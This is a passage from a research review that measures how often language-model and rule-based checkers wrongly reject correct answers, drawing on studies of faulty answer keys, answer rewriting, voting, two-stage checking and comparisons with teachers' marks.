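Lee and colleagues conclude that the models put their own knowledge above the reference. A control supports this conclusion, because the loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the false reference was an answer that the judge itself had given. The conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer therefore matters more than the swapping of the reference. But the conclusion fits only some rows of the table. If GPT-4o had put its own knowledge first, it would have accepted the true answers, and it rejected 86% of those as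 well. GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B behaved more as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own answer, while the small Qwen3 reasoning model mostly accepted an answer that agreed with either. A checker like GPT-4o is the worst of these for a student, because any disagreement between the model and the key counts against the student, whatever they wrote.

Some of these rejections may be reasonable, since a human marker might well suspect a misprint in a strange key. In one question about *The Jungle Book*, the false reference names Mowgli's main enemy as Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the matching answer incorrect. When the false references were plausible, as in the glacier example, GPT-4o rejected 40% of the matching answers to science questions instead of 86%. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the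 reference narrowed the gap in accuracy between true and random false references from 49 points to 34 on the science questions.

In a classroom the reference is usually right, and the danger is a model whose own answer is wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025) covers that case, which *Judging Against the Reference* does not. It collected human judgments of 1,200 model-written answers, many to finance questions, and sorted the questions by whether the judging model could answer them itself. It measured the judge's agreement with the human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

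On the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its agreement (kappa) without a reference was 0.30 on one marking task and 0.16 on another. Giving it its own wrong answer as the reference lowered this to 0.16 and 0.13, while a reference written by a human raised it to 0.83 and 0.81. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the human reference gave 0.92 and 0.59. So a correct reference removed most of the disagreement, and there is no consistent sign that GPT-4o's own wrong answer still affected its marking. But kappa combines false rejections with false acceptances, so these figures could hide a few cases where GPT-4o still rejected correct answers.

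Having no key does much more harm on hard problems than on easy ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites one in which a checker judged answers without a key. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Hard problems could be harder to mark for other reasons, such as longer answers, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model used its own failed attempt as the key.

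### Faulty answer keys

GPT-5 almost always followed the answer key, so when the key was wrong, it rejected 92% of correct answers. As models follow the key more closely, their own answers affect the verdict less and errors in the key matter more.

Yeadon and colleagues found the same deference in physics. GPT-3.5, rather than students, wrote the answers, and the models marked each one with no solution, with the official solution, and with a deliberately false one. Every model's marks were further from the human marks with the false solution than with no solution. For a cluster of answers, the error was between 80% and 100% of the available marks, because the model gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution. The models still ranked the answers fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation with human marks was 0.85 without a solution and 0.74 with the false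 one, so a teacher who checked only the ranking might miss the problem.

In *No Free Labels*, a reference containing a mistake made judges reject more correct answers, but a reference from an unrelated question did not. On average, the models seem to have relied on a nearly correct key and ignored an obviously irrelevant one. A teacher's key is far more likely to contain a small mistake than to belong to another question.

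The prompt in *No Free Labels* states that the reference answer is always correct, so a checker that rejects a correct answer because of a false key is following its instructions. GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference anyway. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two American savings products. GPT-4o pointed out the inaccuracies and marked the correct answer correct. The same tendency made GPT-4o reject answers in the swapped-reference experiment, but here it would have kept a student from being wrongly marked down.

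How often keys are wrong depends heavily on where they come from. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference programs in HumanEval are wrong, and that one study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database queries. The same study collected answers marked wrong to use as training data and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Some of the keys were incomplete, and in other cases the program comparing answers had missed an equivalent form, so that figure doesn't measure key errors alone. None of these are teachers' own answer keys. A teacher writing twenty solutions for a familiar topic may make fewer mistakes, or more if rushed.

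The code review replication gives an example of such a mistake. One programming task asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The task's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but the right answer is 5, because 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A checker that relied on the example would reject every correct student solution.

A faulty key can also distort the measurement of false rejections. In the code experiments, the models never saw the reference programs, which served only to score the verdicts. If a reference program was faulty and a model rejected it, the researchers counted a false rejection although the model was right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. It found that 77 were defective, many only for extreme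 inputs such as very large numbers. Another 29 had ambiguous requirements, the search found no defect in 23, and 6 kept their existing classification.

More than half of the programs behind these "false" rejections were therefore faulty. The search concentrated on rejected programs and could have missed defects in accepted ones, so the corrected false rejection rates may be a little too low. Still, the correction is large enough to suggest that a high false rejection rate in a paper may reflect errors in the answer key as much as errors by the model.

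### Giving the verdict first

A language model writes its output in order, so a verdict cannot draw on a comparison that comes after it. All of Jin and Chen's prompts described so far put the verdict before the explanation. If this order causes false rejections, making the model compare the student's answer with the supplied solution first should reduce them.

Their 2025 paper tested two prompts for doing so. One had the model list what the program was supposed to do and check each item before deciding. The other had it describe the required behaviour and the program's actual behaviour separately, then compare them point by point. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false rejections fell from 48% with the verdict-only prompt to 28% with the list and 15% with the two descriptions. Each prompt reduced false rejections in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, although the paper reports large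 improvements across all models and tasks. In one of the exceptions, on another collection of Python tasks called MBPP, the list raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 36% to 52%.

That experiment included only correct programs. A prompt that made the model more lenient towards everything would have looked just as successful, so the result doesn't show that comparing first made the verdicts more accurate.

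Lee and colleagues measured both kinds of error and found that reasoning before the verdict can help or hurt. With plausible false references, writing out its reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's gap in accuracy on all four collections of questions, from 11 points to 2 in the best case. With random false references on the science questions, it widened the gap from 49 points to 66. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In every one, the model had brought in facts that contradicted the reference. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4o reasoned step by step and rejected the Rori student's answer, "=6+6 =12".

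Reasoning learned in training seems to work better than reasoning requested in a prompt. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B rejected 6% of the science answers that matched a false reference, against 85% for the ordinary version. The two versions were trained differently, so the order of reasoning and verdict may not explain the gap. Many current models reason before they write anything the user sees, so a verdict on the first line of the reply may already be based on a comparison, and moving it to the end may change little.

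If skipped comparisons were the main problem, giving the model a finished comparison should help a lot. The code review replication tested this by running each program on the task's examples and showing the model the program's output, the expected output and whether the two matched. False rejections fell by 1.5 points from 16.0%. On the further corrected labels, they fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. A few examples can't prove a program correct, so some uncertainty remained even when the outputs matched. A finished comparison might help more with a student's final number, where a match leaves less uncertainty.

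### Marking the same answer twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same checker can give the same answer different verdicts on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself its self-reliability, and notes that evaluations often leave it out. A single run can't distinguish a checker that always rejects a certain kind of correct answer from one that sometimes does.

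In the code review replication, the models answered 3,341 requests twice because of an overlap between two programs. The verdict changed in 88 cases, or 2.6%, but most of the 3,341 verdicts were easy. Rejections of correct work were much less stable. Of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, 28 (17%) became acceptances the second time.

This suggests marking every rejected answer again before a student sees the result. In the earlier example, where a checker wrongly rejects 40 of 800 correct answers, a second marking would clear about 7 of the 40 and leave 33 if verdicts changed at the same rate. It would also give each rejected wrong answer a second chance to pass. Some of the 167 rejected programs were faulty, so the share of correct student answers cleared could be higher or lower. The replication didn't test re-marking, and it used code, not student answers.

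The 139 rejections that did not change are the larger problem, because they point to a cause that repeats from run to run. A majority vote over several runs doesn't remove such a cause. When GPT-4o reasoned several times about each science question and the majority answer was used, its gap in accuracy with random false references was 65 points, compared with 66 for a single run. Using several different models helps less than expected, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models, used together as judges, are equivalent to about two independent votes.

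## Experiments that rewrite a correct answer

Marking the same answer twice shows whether a checker marks it consistently. A related experiment keeps the question and reference solution the same but rewrites the correct answer before the second marking, for example from 1/2 to 0.5. If the checker accepts the first version and rejects the second, the likely cause is the way the answer is written.

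Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Its main advantage is that nobody has to mark the new answers. If the original is correct and the rewrite keeps its meaning, the rewrite is correct too, so any rejection is a false rejection. A teacher with 50 correct answers and eight ways of rewriting them has 400 test cases. Verdicts also vary by chance, so the tester should have the model mark the unchanged answers again and compare how many verdicts change in each set. Adding some rewrites that change the meaning also helps, because a model that accepted everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

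These are the usual changes, with cases where they stop being harmless:

| Change | Reference | Rewritten answer | Not harmless if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction or decimal | 1/2 | 0.5 | the question asks for a fraction |
| Units | 0.30 euro | 30 cents | the question fixes the unit |
| Rounding | 9.36 | 9.4 | the question asks for two decimal places |
| Order | x = 2 or x = −3 | x = −3 or x = 2 | the answer is a ranking or a pair of coordinates |
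| Notation | 2 ≤ x < 5 | [2, 5) | the question asks for an inequality |
| Unsimplified form | 1/3 | 12/36 | the question says "simplify" |
| Wording | The motor will run | The motor will go on | the new wording loses a required term |
| Language | four | cuatro | the lesson is in English vocabulary |

Unlike the other changes, rounding changes the answer's value, so someone has to decide beforehand how much rounding is acceptable. None of these changes tests how a model marks a valid alternative, such as an unexpected but sound step in a proof.

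Most of the evidence comes from research on training language models, where a program compares huge numbers of answers with a key. Models wrote most of those answers, usually putting the final answer in a marked box and writing formulas in typesetting code, which few school students do. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which forms of a correct answer tend to be marked wrong than of how often this would happen in a class.

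### Full stops, spaces and words

The most thorough rewriting experiment tested rule-based checkers, not language models. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers in mathematics and ran the results through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept the meaning.

Those figures overstate how well some of the checkers perform, because Xin scored each one only on the forms it is supposed to handle. The best-scoring checker, for example, rejected every unreduced fraction, but those rejections didn't count against it. The paper's figures imply that, of all 31,266 rewrites that kept the meaning, the best checkers accepted about 87% and the worst about 42%. These percentages are the relevant ones for a school, because they include correct answers marked wrong for being in an unsupported form.

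Hard mathematics caused few of the failures. In its default setting, one checker accepted 1/2 but rejected 1/2 followed by a full stop. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of that checker's failures. Putting "The answer is" before a correct answer reduced acceptance to between 28% and 49% for three of the checkers. Xin also tested answers that were off by one. One checker accepted 10,001 for 10,000 because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is harmless for small whole numbers but too generous for large ones.

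Checkers can also reject correct answers that nobody has deliberately rewritten. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small DeepSeek model answer a large collection of maths problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer and had been rejected by a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models then marked these responses again, and the researchers counted as correct the 87,000 (38.5%) that both accepted. They read 200 of these themselves and found one mistake.

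The 38.5% is the share of "incorrect" verdicts that were given to correct answers, not a false rejection rate. It may be a little low, because a correct answer didn't count if either of the two models wrongly rejected it.

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The most common was language, mainly cases where the answer or the key contained words as well as symbols. Formatting came second, such as a missing space or a different style of bracket, and notation third, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. A person would hardly notice any of these three while marking. The remaining causes included misunderstandings of meaning. A language model assigned the causes, so the order is approximate.

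### Do language models do better?

A recent model can do much better than algebra software at marking answers written in unusual forms. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a set of "milestone" questions to find where models fail at multi-step maths, and marked the answers with a strict symbolic checker. As an audit, they also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mark 997 of the responses. It accepted 127 that the checker had rejected, and rejected only one of the 168 that the checker had accepted.

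One of the researchers then judged a sample of 40 of the 127 without seeing either verdict. Six of the responses broke off before giving an answer to judge. Of the other 34, 18 were correct answers that the symbolic checker couldn't parse or match, 6 had a faulty reference answer, and GPT-5.5 had misjudged 10. Eight of those 10 stopped partway through without a final answer, and GPT-5.5 had accepted them for their reasoning.

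Of the 127 disagreements, 125 were among the 698 responses to problems whose answers can take many forms, and only two were among the 299 responses to a competition where every answer is a whole number. The audit can't show how often GPT-5.5 rejects correct answers overall, because nobody checked the 702 responses that both had rejected.

Gupta and Joshi report another language model that did worse than the rules it was supposed to improve on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi credit both results to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* studies how to train a model when the checker that rewards it makes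 mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi do not name the language model. Cai and colleagues use a "lightweight" one to recheck answers that the rules reject, and if that is the model behind the figures, the figures are weak evidence about a large model from late 2026. The figures also don't show that language models are lenient in general. Gupta and Joshi also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score maths answers, which rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

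Larger models have also struggled on hard cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, started with over 1.3 million model responses and discarded those on which several weaker checkers agreed. People then labelled the cases still in dispute, and most of the test set came from these. On its maths questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.9% and an F1 of 0.35, while the researchers' own largest checker had 84.1% and 0.81.

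The paper doesn't give false rejection rates, but these scores put a lower limit on GPT-4o's. If F1 refers to correct answers, as is usual, the larger checker's scores imply that at least 33% of the maths responses were correct. GPT-4o's scores imply that the correct responses it accepted made up only about 10% of the total, so it rejected at least 70% of the correct ones. That is a very poor result, but the answers were chosen because checkers disagree about them, and GPT-4o gave its verdict without reasoning first.

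Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each reference answer in up to three equivalent forms, confirmed the equivalence with algebra software, and added the rewrites to their checker's training data. This raised the mid-sized checker's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. Schools usually can't retrain their checkers, but the gain suggests that some errors come from too little training on equivalent forms.

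### Rewording science answers

Software can verify that two formulas are equivalent, but it can't do this for sentences. This limitation matters in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* by Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), who had the open model Qwen 2.5 72B mark real students' short answers to science questions using a reference answer and a marking guide. A program then altered the answers by paraphrasing them, replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors or inserting extra words.

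Paraphrasing made almost no difference to how well the model agreed with the human labels. Substituting synonyms lowered agreement the most, but this may not mean that the model depends on the student using the expected words, because the substitutions could change an answer's meaning. In one example, the program changed a student's "the motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off." The model correctly rejected the new answer, since the circuit had no alarm.

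In the other printed example, the student had explained well why topaz was the hardest of several minerals, and the program's rewrite was barely grammatical. The model rejected the rewrite too. That verdict may be defensible, but the model's explanation was that the student had named quartz, which appeared nowhere in the answer.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the synonyms sometimes changed the meaning. Two examples can't show how often this happened, but they make the drop for synonyms poor evidence of false rejections. The result for paraphrases is more encouraging, but it measures overall agreement with the labels on right and wrong answers together, so a few extra rejections could go unnoticed. Anyone who repeats this kind of test with written answers needs a person to read the rewrites first.

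### Equivalent but not simplified

A rewritten answer can be mathematically equivalent to the correct one and still be wrong if the question asks for a particular form. Liu and colleagues instruct their annotators and checker to reject an equivalent formula when the question asks for a simplified expression. By contrast, Cai and colleagues' example of a false rejection is 12/36 marked wrong against a key of 1/3. Xin counts unreduced fractions as equivalent in the experiment but calls them "mathematical non-equivalences" when discussing other studies.

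A teacher would agree with Liu and colleagues if the task was "Simplify 12/36." A checker that tests only for equal value would give full marks to a student who copied out the question. It would also accept x² − 9 as an answer to "Factorise x² − 9", although the student has factorised nothing. But if the task is to find what fraction of a class of 36 walks to school, and 12 pupils do, most teachers would accept 12/36, perhaps with a note that it simplifies. Some would take off a mark because the class has a rule about lowest terms.

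A checker therefore needs both the question and the teacher's rules about form. In an experiment, the simplest solution is to test unsimplified forms separately from the other rewrites, using some questions that require simplification and some that don't.

### Ten runs and nine judges

One remedy for a checker that sometimes rejects equivalent forms is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. In 2025, researchers tried this on 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions. Six language models had written the solutions, and people had marked them all. Three OpenAI models compared each solution with the correct answer, once and then ten times, with instructions to accept any equivalent answer.

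The researchers published only the accuracy and the share of solutions that each model marked correct, but both error rates follow from these. Let $e$ be the share of verdicts that disagree with the human marks, $m$ the share the model accepts and $h$ the share the humans accept. False rejections and false acceptances add up to $e$, and false acceptances exceed false rejections by $m - h$. As a share of all solutions, false rejections are therefore

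$$\frac{e - (m - h)}{2}.$$

For GPT-4o with one run, this is (9.36 − 3.90)/2, or 2.73% of all solutions. Since people marked 43.97% of the solutions correct, its false rejection rate was 6.2%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, ten runs | False rejection rate, one run | False rejection rate, ten runs | False acceptance rate, one run | False acceptance rate, ten runs |
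|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 91.9% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.4% | 94.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.3% | 93.1% | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.5% |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and removed between 2% and 23% of the false rejections. Results on some questions were much worse than the averages. On one of the 20, GPT-4.1 nano rejected 64% of the correct solutions with one run and 65% with ten. Voting raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 21% to 28% on another question and lowered it from 26% to 16% on a third.

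This is expected, because majority voting makes a checker do more consistently whatever it already does most of the time. If a checker rejects a particular correct answer in 20% of runs, a majority of nine runs will reject it only about 2% of the time. If the checker rejects it in 80% of runs, the majority will reject it 98% of the time.

The human marks may also be open to dispute. On one question, people accepted 90% of the solutions and every model accepted about 99%. The prompt contained the solution and the correct answer but not the question, so it didn't show whether the question required a particular form. The gap could mean that people applied a stricter rule about form, or that all three models made the same mistake.

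If nine different models each rejected 10% of correct answers and erred independently, a majority vote would wrongly reject fewer than one in 1,000. Real models often make the same mistakes, which is why, by the earlier estimate, nine judges are worth about two independent votes. In the study behind that estimate, which Gupta and Joshi review, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. But in another study in their survey, a method that allows for shared errors beat majority voting on most of the benchmarks tested.

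Nine rejections of a student's unusual answer are therefore much weaker evidence of a mistake than they appear. For example, five models all gave zero to correct physics answers.

Votes may be more useful for deciding which answers a teacher should see. Deng and colleagues ran their checker ten times on each science answer and withheld the verdict if too few runs agreed. For right-or-wrong marking, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but reduced the share of answers marked automatically from 98.2% to 85.6%. Even at the 95% threshold, nearly a fifth of the verdicts were wrong by the human labels, and a school that sent only the split votes to a teacher would miss those errors.

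### Algebra software first, then a language model

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they miss some forms of correct answers that language models can recognise. Several groups have therefore combined the two. The rule-based checker goes first, and only the answers it rejects go to the language model, which can overturn the rejection. Xu and colleagues built a small language model, TinyV, for this second stage, and Cai and colleagues describe their second stage as an appeal.

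With this arrangement, a correct answer is marked wrong only if both stages reject it. In the MATH-500 figures above, the rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and the language model rejected 16.2%. If the two erred independently, the combination would reject 0.104 × 0.162, or about 1.7%. The true figure is probably higher, since both can reject an answer written in an unusual form, but it can't exceed the 10.4% of the rules alone. The language model also can't reject an answer that plainly matches the key, because the rules accept it first.

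The drawback is that the combination would accept 33.6% of wrong answers, the same share as the language model alone, because the rules accepted none and would send them all to the model. Published results don't settle whether the benefit outweighs this drawback in marking. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV improved the scores of the models trained with it by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, but that its own false acceptance rate is missing. Those gains are in how well a model learns, and a student may respond to wrong verdicts quite differently.

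A more selective appeal might avoid much of this downside. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the symbolic checker's reason for rejecting an answer nearly always indicated whether the checker or GPT-5.5 was right. When the checker had failed to parse the answer, the checker or the key was at fault in 21 of the 22 cases judged. When it had found no final answer, GPT-5.5 was wrong to accept in 8 of 9. A classroom system could send answers that fail to parse to a language model, and ask the student for a final answer when the checker finds none. The numbers are small and nobody has tested the idea with students, but it would be easy to try.

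The first stage can settle more answers in some subjects than in others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, reports that rule-based checkers missed on average 7% to 14% of correct maths answers, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. In science, the language model would therefore have to judge about half of the correct answers, and its own false rejection rate would matter almost as much as if it worked alone.

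## Comparisons with teachers' marks on typed student work

Rewriting correct answers shows which forms a checker fails to recognise, but not how often students use those forms. To measure that, researchers take real student answers that teachers or a tutoring system have already marked, have a checker mark them again, and compare the results. These answers include whatever students type, from stray punctuation to unexpected methods. The main weakness is that the original marks are treated as correct even when they are wrong.

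### What accuracy and kappa leave out

A study that publishes all four combinations of mark and verdict gives both error rates directly. Most studies publish a summary instead, often accuracy or Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the teacher's marks. The chance level, $p_e$, is the share that would match if the checker gave the same number of "correct" verdicts but assigned them to answers at random.

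Kappa treats the two kinds of error alike, just as accuracy does. These two invented checkers each mark 500 correct and 500 wrong answers:

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 18% |

A student who answers correctly is nine times as likely to be marked wrong by Checker B, and neither summary shows it.

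Real checkers' errors can be just as lopsided. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. False rejections made up 10.8% of all verdicts and false acceptances 0.9%. The model rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

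### Short answers typed on a phone

The Rori records allow the same calculation for real students. Henkel and colleagues published AMMORE, a collection of 53,031 answers from 2,508 people who used the tutor at home between January and April 2024. Many of these answers are trivial to mark, so the researchers built a harder subset by removing duplicates, correct answers identical to the expected one, and wrong answers that a program could easily reject, such as a different whole number. That left 1,528 correct and 2,935 wrong answers.

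Every method in the table had the expected answer. The false rejection rates come from the published recall for correct answers.

| Method | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | 61% | 1% | 79% | 0.44 |
| Text processing | 7% | 3% | 96% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 15% | 2% | 94% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, yes or no, with three examples | 19% | 1% | 93% | 0.83 |
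| GPT-4, reasoning first | 6% | 2% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Text processing, then GPT-4 | 5% | 3% | 96% | 0.92 |

GPT-4 with a yes-or-no prompt rejected twice as many correct answers as the text-processing program, which mostly tidied up spacing and number formats, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The rejection rates would be lower across all of Rori's answers, because the subset leaves out correct answers that match the expected answer exactly.

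Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4 stricter. All three showed correct answers, such as an option letter followed by its value. GPT-4 may have treated them as the only variations to allow, but the experiment didn't test this.

The last row shows the two-stage arrangement described earlier. It rejected 5% of the correct answers. If the program's and GPT-4's errors had been independent, it would have rejected only about 1%, so GPT-4 must also have rejected many of the correct answers that the program rejected. The combination accepted 3% of the wrong answers, about the same as the program alone.

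Reasoning before marking reduced the rejections but also caused some strange ones. One question asked for the value of the 7 in 4,170,348. GPT-4o was given the expected answer, option D (70,000), and the student typed "d". The model reasoned that the 7 was in the hundred-thousands place, chose C, and marked the student wrong. It also rejected "À" for "A", which the human reviewers accepted as a slip on a phone keyboard.

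The preprint *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reported that having the model reason before marking handled 92% of the difficult cases and raised overall accuracy from 98.7% to 99.9%. The journal version gives 97% for the difficult cases and an overall rise from 96% to 97%. But these overall figures match the accuracies of text processing and GPT-4 on the hard subset, so they probably don't describe all 53,000 answers.

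Henkel and colleagues also used the marks to estimate which lessons each student had mastered. Estimates based on the baseline program's marks differed from those based on human marks for 165 of 2,388 students (6.9%), compared with 61 (2.6%) for GPT-4 with reasoning. The paper calls the baseline "text processing" in one place and string matching in another. If it was string matching, as the method description indicates, the improvement is weak evidence that GPT-4 would outperform a decent rule-based program.

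The errors were also concentrated in certain lessons and students. Many came from a lesson on turning decimals into fractions, because string matching doesn't recognise equivalent fractions. One student had mastered every completed lesson according to the human marks, but none according to string matching.

### Worked solutions

*MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) tested models on full solutions to word problems. Six university students produced 4,048 solutions, and three experts in mathematics education judged 3,050 of them correct. The students worked on paper, and the researchers typed up their work for the models. Most of the models marked the test solutions both with and without a reference solution.

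The paper gives only F-scores, which combine the two errors. The calculation below assumes that the scores refer to correct answers, as the published values suggest. With $p$ for the share of answers that are correct, $r$ for the false rejection rate and $a$ for the false acceptance rate, as before,

$$r = 1 - \frac{F}{2-F}\left(1 + a\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right).$$

The false acceptance rate is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, which gives a range for $r$. This calculation assumes that about 75% of the test solutions were correct, as in the whole collection.

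| Model | F-score, no reference | False rejection rate | F-score, with reference | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 73–80% | 50% | 56–67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 33–50% | 77% | 17–37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 0–21% | 87% | 0–24% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned for this task | 92% | 0–14% | 95% | 0–9% |
| o1-mini | 95% | 0–10% | not tested | not tested |

The reference solution clearly reduced GPT-3.5's false rejections, since the ranges with and without it don't overlap, but the model still rejected more than half of the correct work. Hsu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often rejected a solution with the right final answer because the student had skipped intermediate steps. For Llama 3 70B, we can't tell from the scores whether the reference helped or hurt. Those scores are also less impressive than they look, because a checker that accepted everything would score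 about 86%.

A checker's accuracy can vary widely between students. Without a reference, Llama 3 8B's verdicts were right for 70% of one student's solutions and 55% of another's. The second student had solved 81% of the problems correctly but wrote almost no words. The model must have rejected at least 32% of this student's correct solutions, even if it accepted every wrong one. The terse working may have been the reason, but six students are too few to tell.

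### Single steps in tutoring software

Some tutoring systems can judge every step a student takes because they are programmed with the acceptable ones. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) used three families of such tutors to test language models. The models saw a description of the screen and one proposed action, but no reference solution, and had to say whether the action was correct.

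Each cell gives the false rejection rate followed by the false acceptance rate:

| Model | CTAT | Apprentice | OATutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% / 64% | 13% / 53% | 20% / 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% / 75% | 12% / 78% | 8% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 72% / 57% | 25% / 50% | 29% / 61% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 40% / 69% | 18% / 51% | 9% / 83% |

In the CTAT tutors, accuracy on correct actions ranged from 28% for GPT-4o to 81% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of these actions came from students. The tutoring software generated the correct ones, and DeepSeek-V2.5 supplied wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 57% of the wrong actions but only 28% of the correct ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. The cause may have been an error in interpreting how the tutor worked or how the screen was described, rather than in judging the mathematics.

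The Apprentice results are better evidence for a classroom because they draw on about 15,000 recorded student transactions, though they also include actions generated by the tutor and by DeepSeek. The models rejected between 12% and 25% of the correct actions in the Apprentice data. CTAT tutors sometimes allow dozens of correct next actions, while Apprentice tutors allow one or two. This difference fits the evidence that models struggle with valid alternatives, but the tutors also differ in subject matter and screen layout.

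In the Apprentice tutors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 47% of the wrong actions and 13% of the correct ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart, though far too little for a tutor. Weitekamp and colleagues conclude that no model beat chance at spotting wrong actions, because none identified more than 50% of them. This is too harsh, since a checker that accepts most actions will fall below 50% on wrong ones even if it has some ability to distinguish them from correct ones.

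### Exams marked in points

Exam questions usually carry several marks, and studies of them tend to report the average size of the difference between the model's marks and the teacher's, but usually not whether the model's marks were higher or lower.

For example, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, July 2026) doesn't give enough information to calculate a false rejection rate. Six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini marked 28 scripts from a university exam in discrete mathematics. The models had the instructor's rubric, but the paper doesn't mention a reference solution. One prompt told them to require explicit evidence and complete justification, and the other told them to give credit for valid ideas even if the notation or presentation was imperfect.

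The lenient prompt reduced the average error for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, with its error on the exam total falling from 12.7 points to 8.0. The lenient prompt would have increased the error if the models had already been giving too many marks, so the strict prompt probably made them withhold marks that the human graders had given.

Even the best result was poor. The published error measures imply that the students' totals spanned about 30 points, so an error of 8 is more than a quarter of that range. With the lenient prompt, the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals also fell from 0.58 to 0.34, although with 28 students this could be due to chance. The chat interfaces may have contributed to the poor results. Gemini sometimes failed to find the uploaded file, and the researchers had to split the scripts into three batches for one version of Gemini.

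Fully correct answers allow a more direct measurement, because any deduction from them is a mistake. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) includes the 652 fully correct physics answers described earlier. When the five models had the official solution, their averaged marks on these answers fell 8.4% short of full marks. At most 8.4% of the answers can therefore have received zero, and at least 8.4% must have lost marks. Most of these questions carried only one or two marks, so the false rejection rate is probably close to 8.4%.

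Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the average, withholding 4.1% with or without the solution. The human markers were off by 5.4% when measured against their own majority vote. With a deliberately false solution, the models' averaged marks fell short by 47.4%. Yeadon and colleagues warn that real student work would probably be harder to mark, since the answers in this test came from language models.

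Habibullah and colleagues compared models' marks with teachers' marks on real scripts from two computer science exams, one with 570 students and the other with 1,038, and reported whether the models marked too high or too low. On the first exam, which was out of 35, a small Gemini model marked 1.8 points too low on average with the reference solution and 3.3 points too high without it. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight model, marked 7.4 points too low with the solution, and removing it reduced the error by about 3 points. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that Qwen followed the reference solution too closely. Removing the solution made almost no difference to Qwen on the second exam, so the effect may depend on how far students' programs differ from the teacher's.

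### Models from late 2026

We found no study of typed student work that reports false rejections and false acceptances separately for models released in the second half of 2026. The November 2026 code review experiment separates them for some of these models, but it used benchmark programs and no reference solution.

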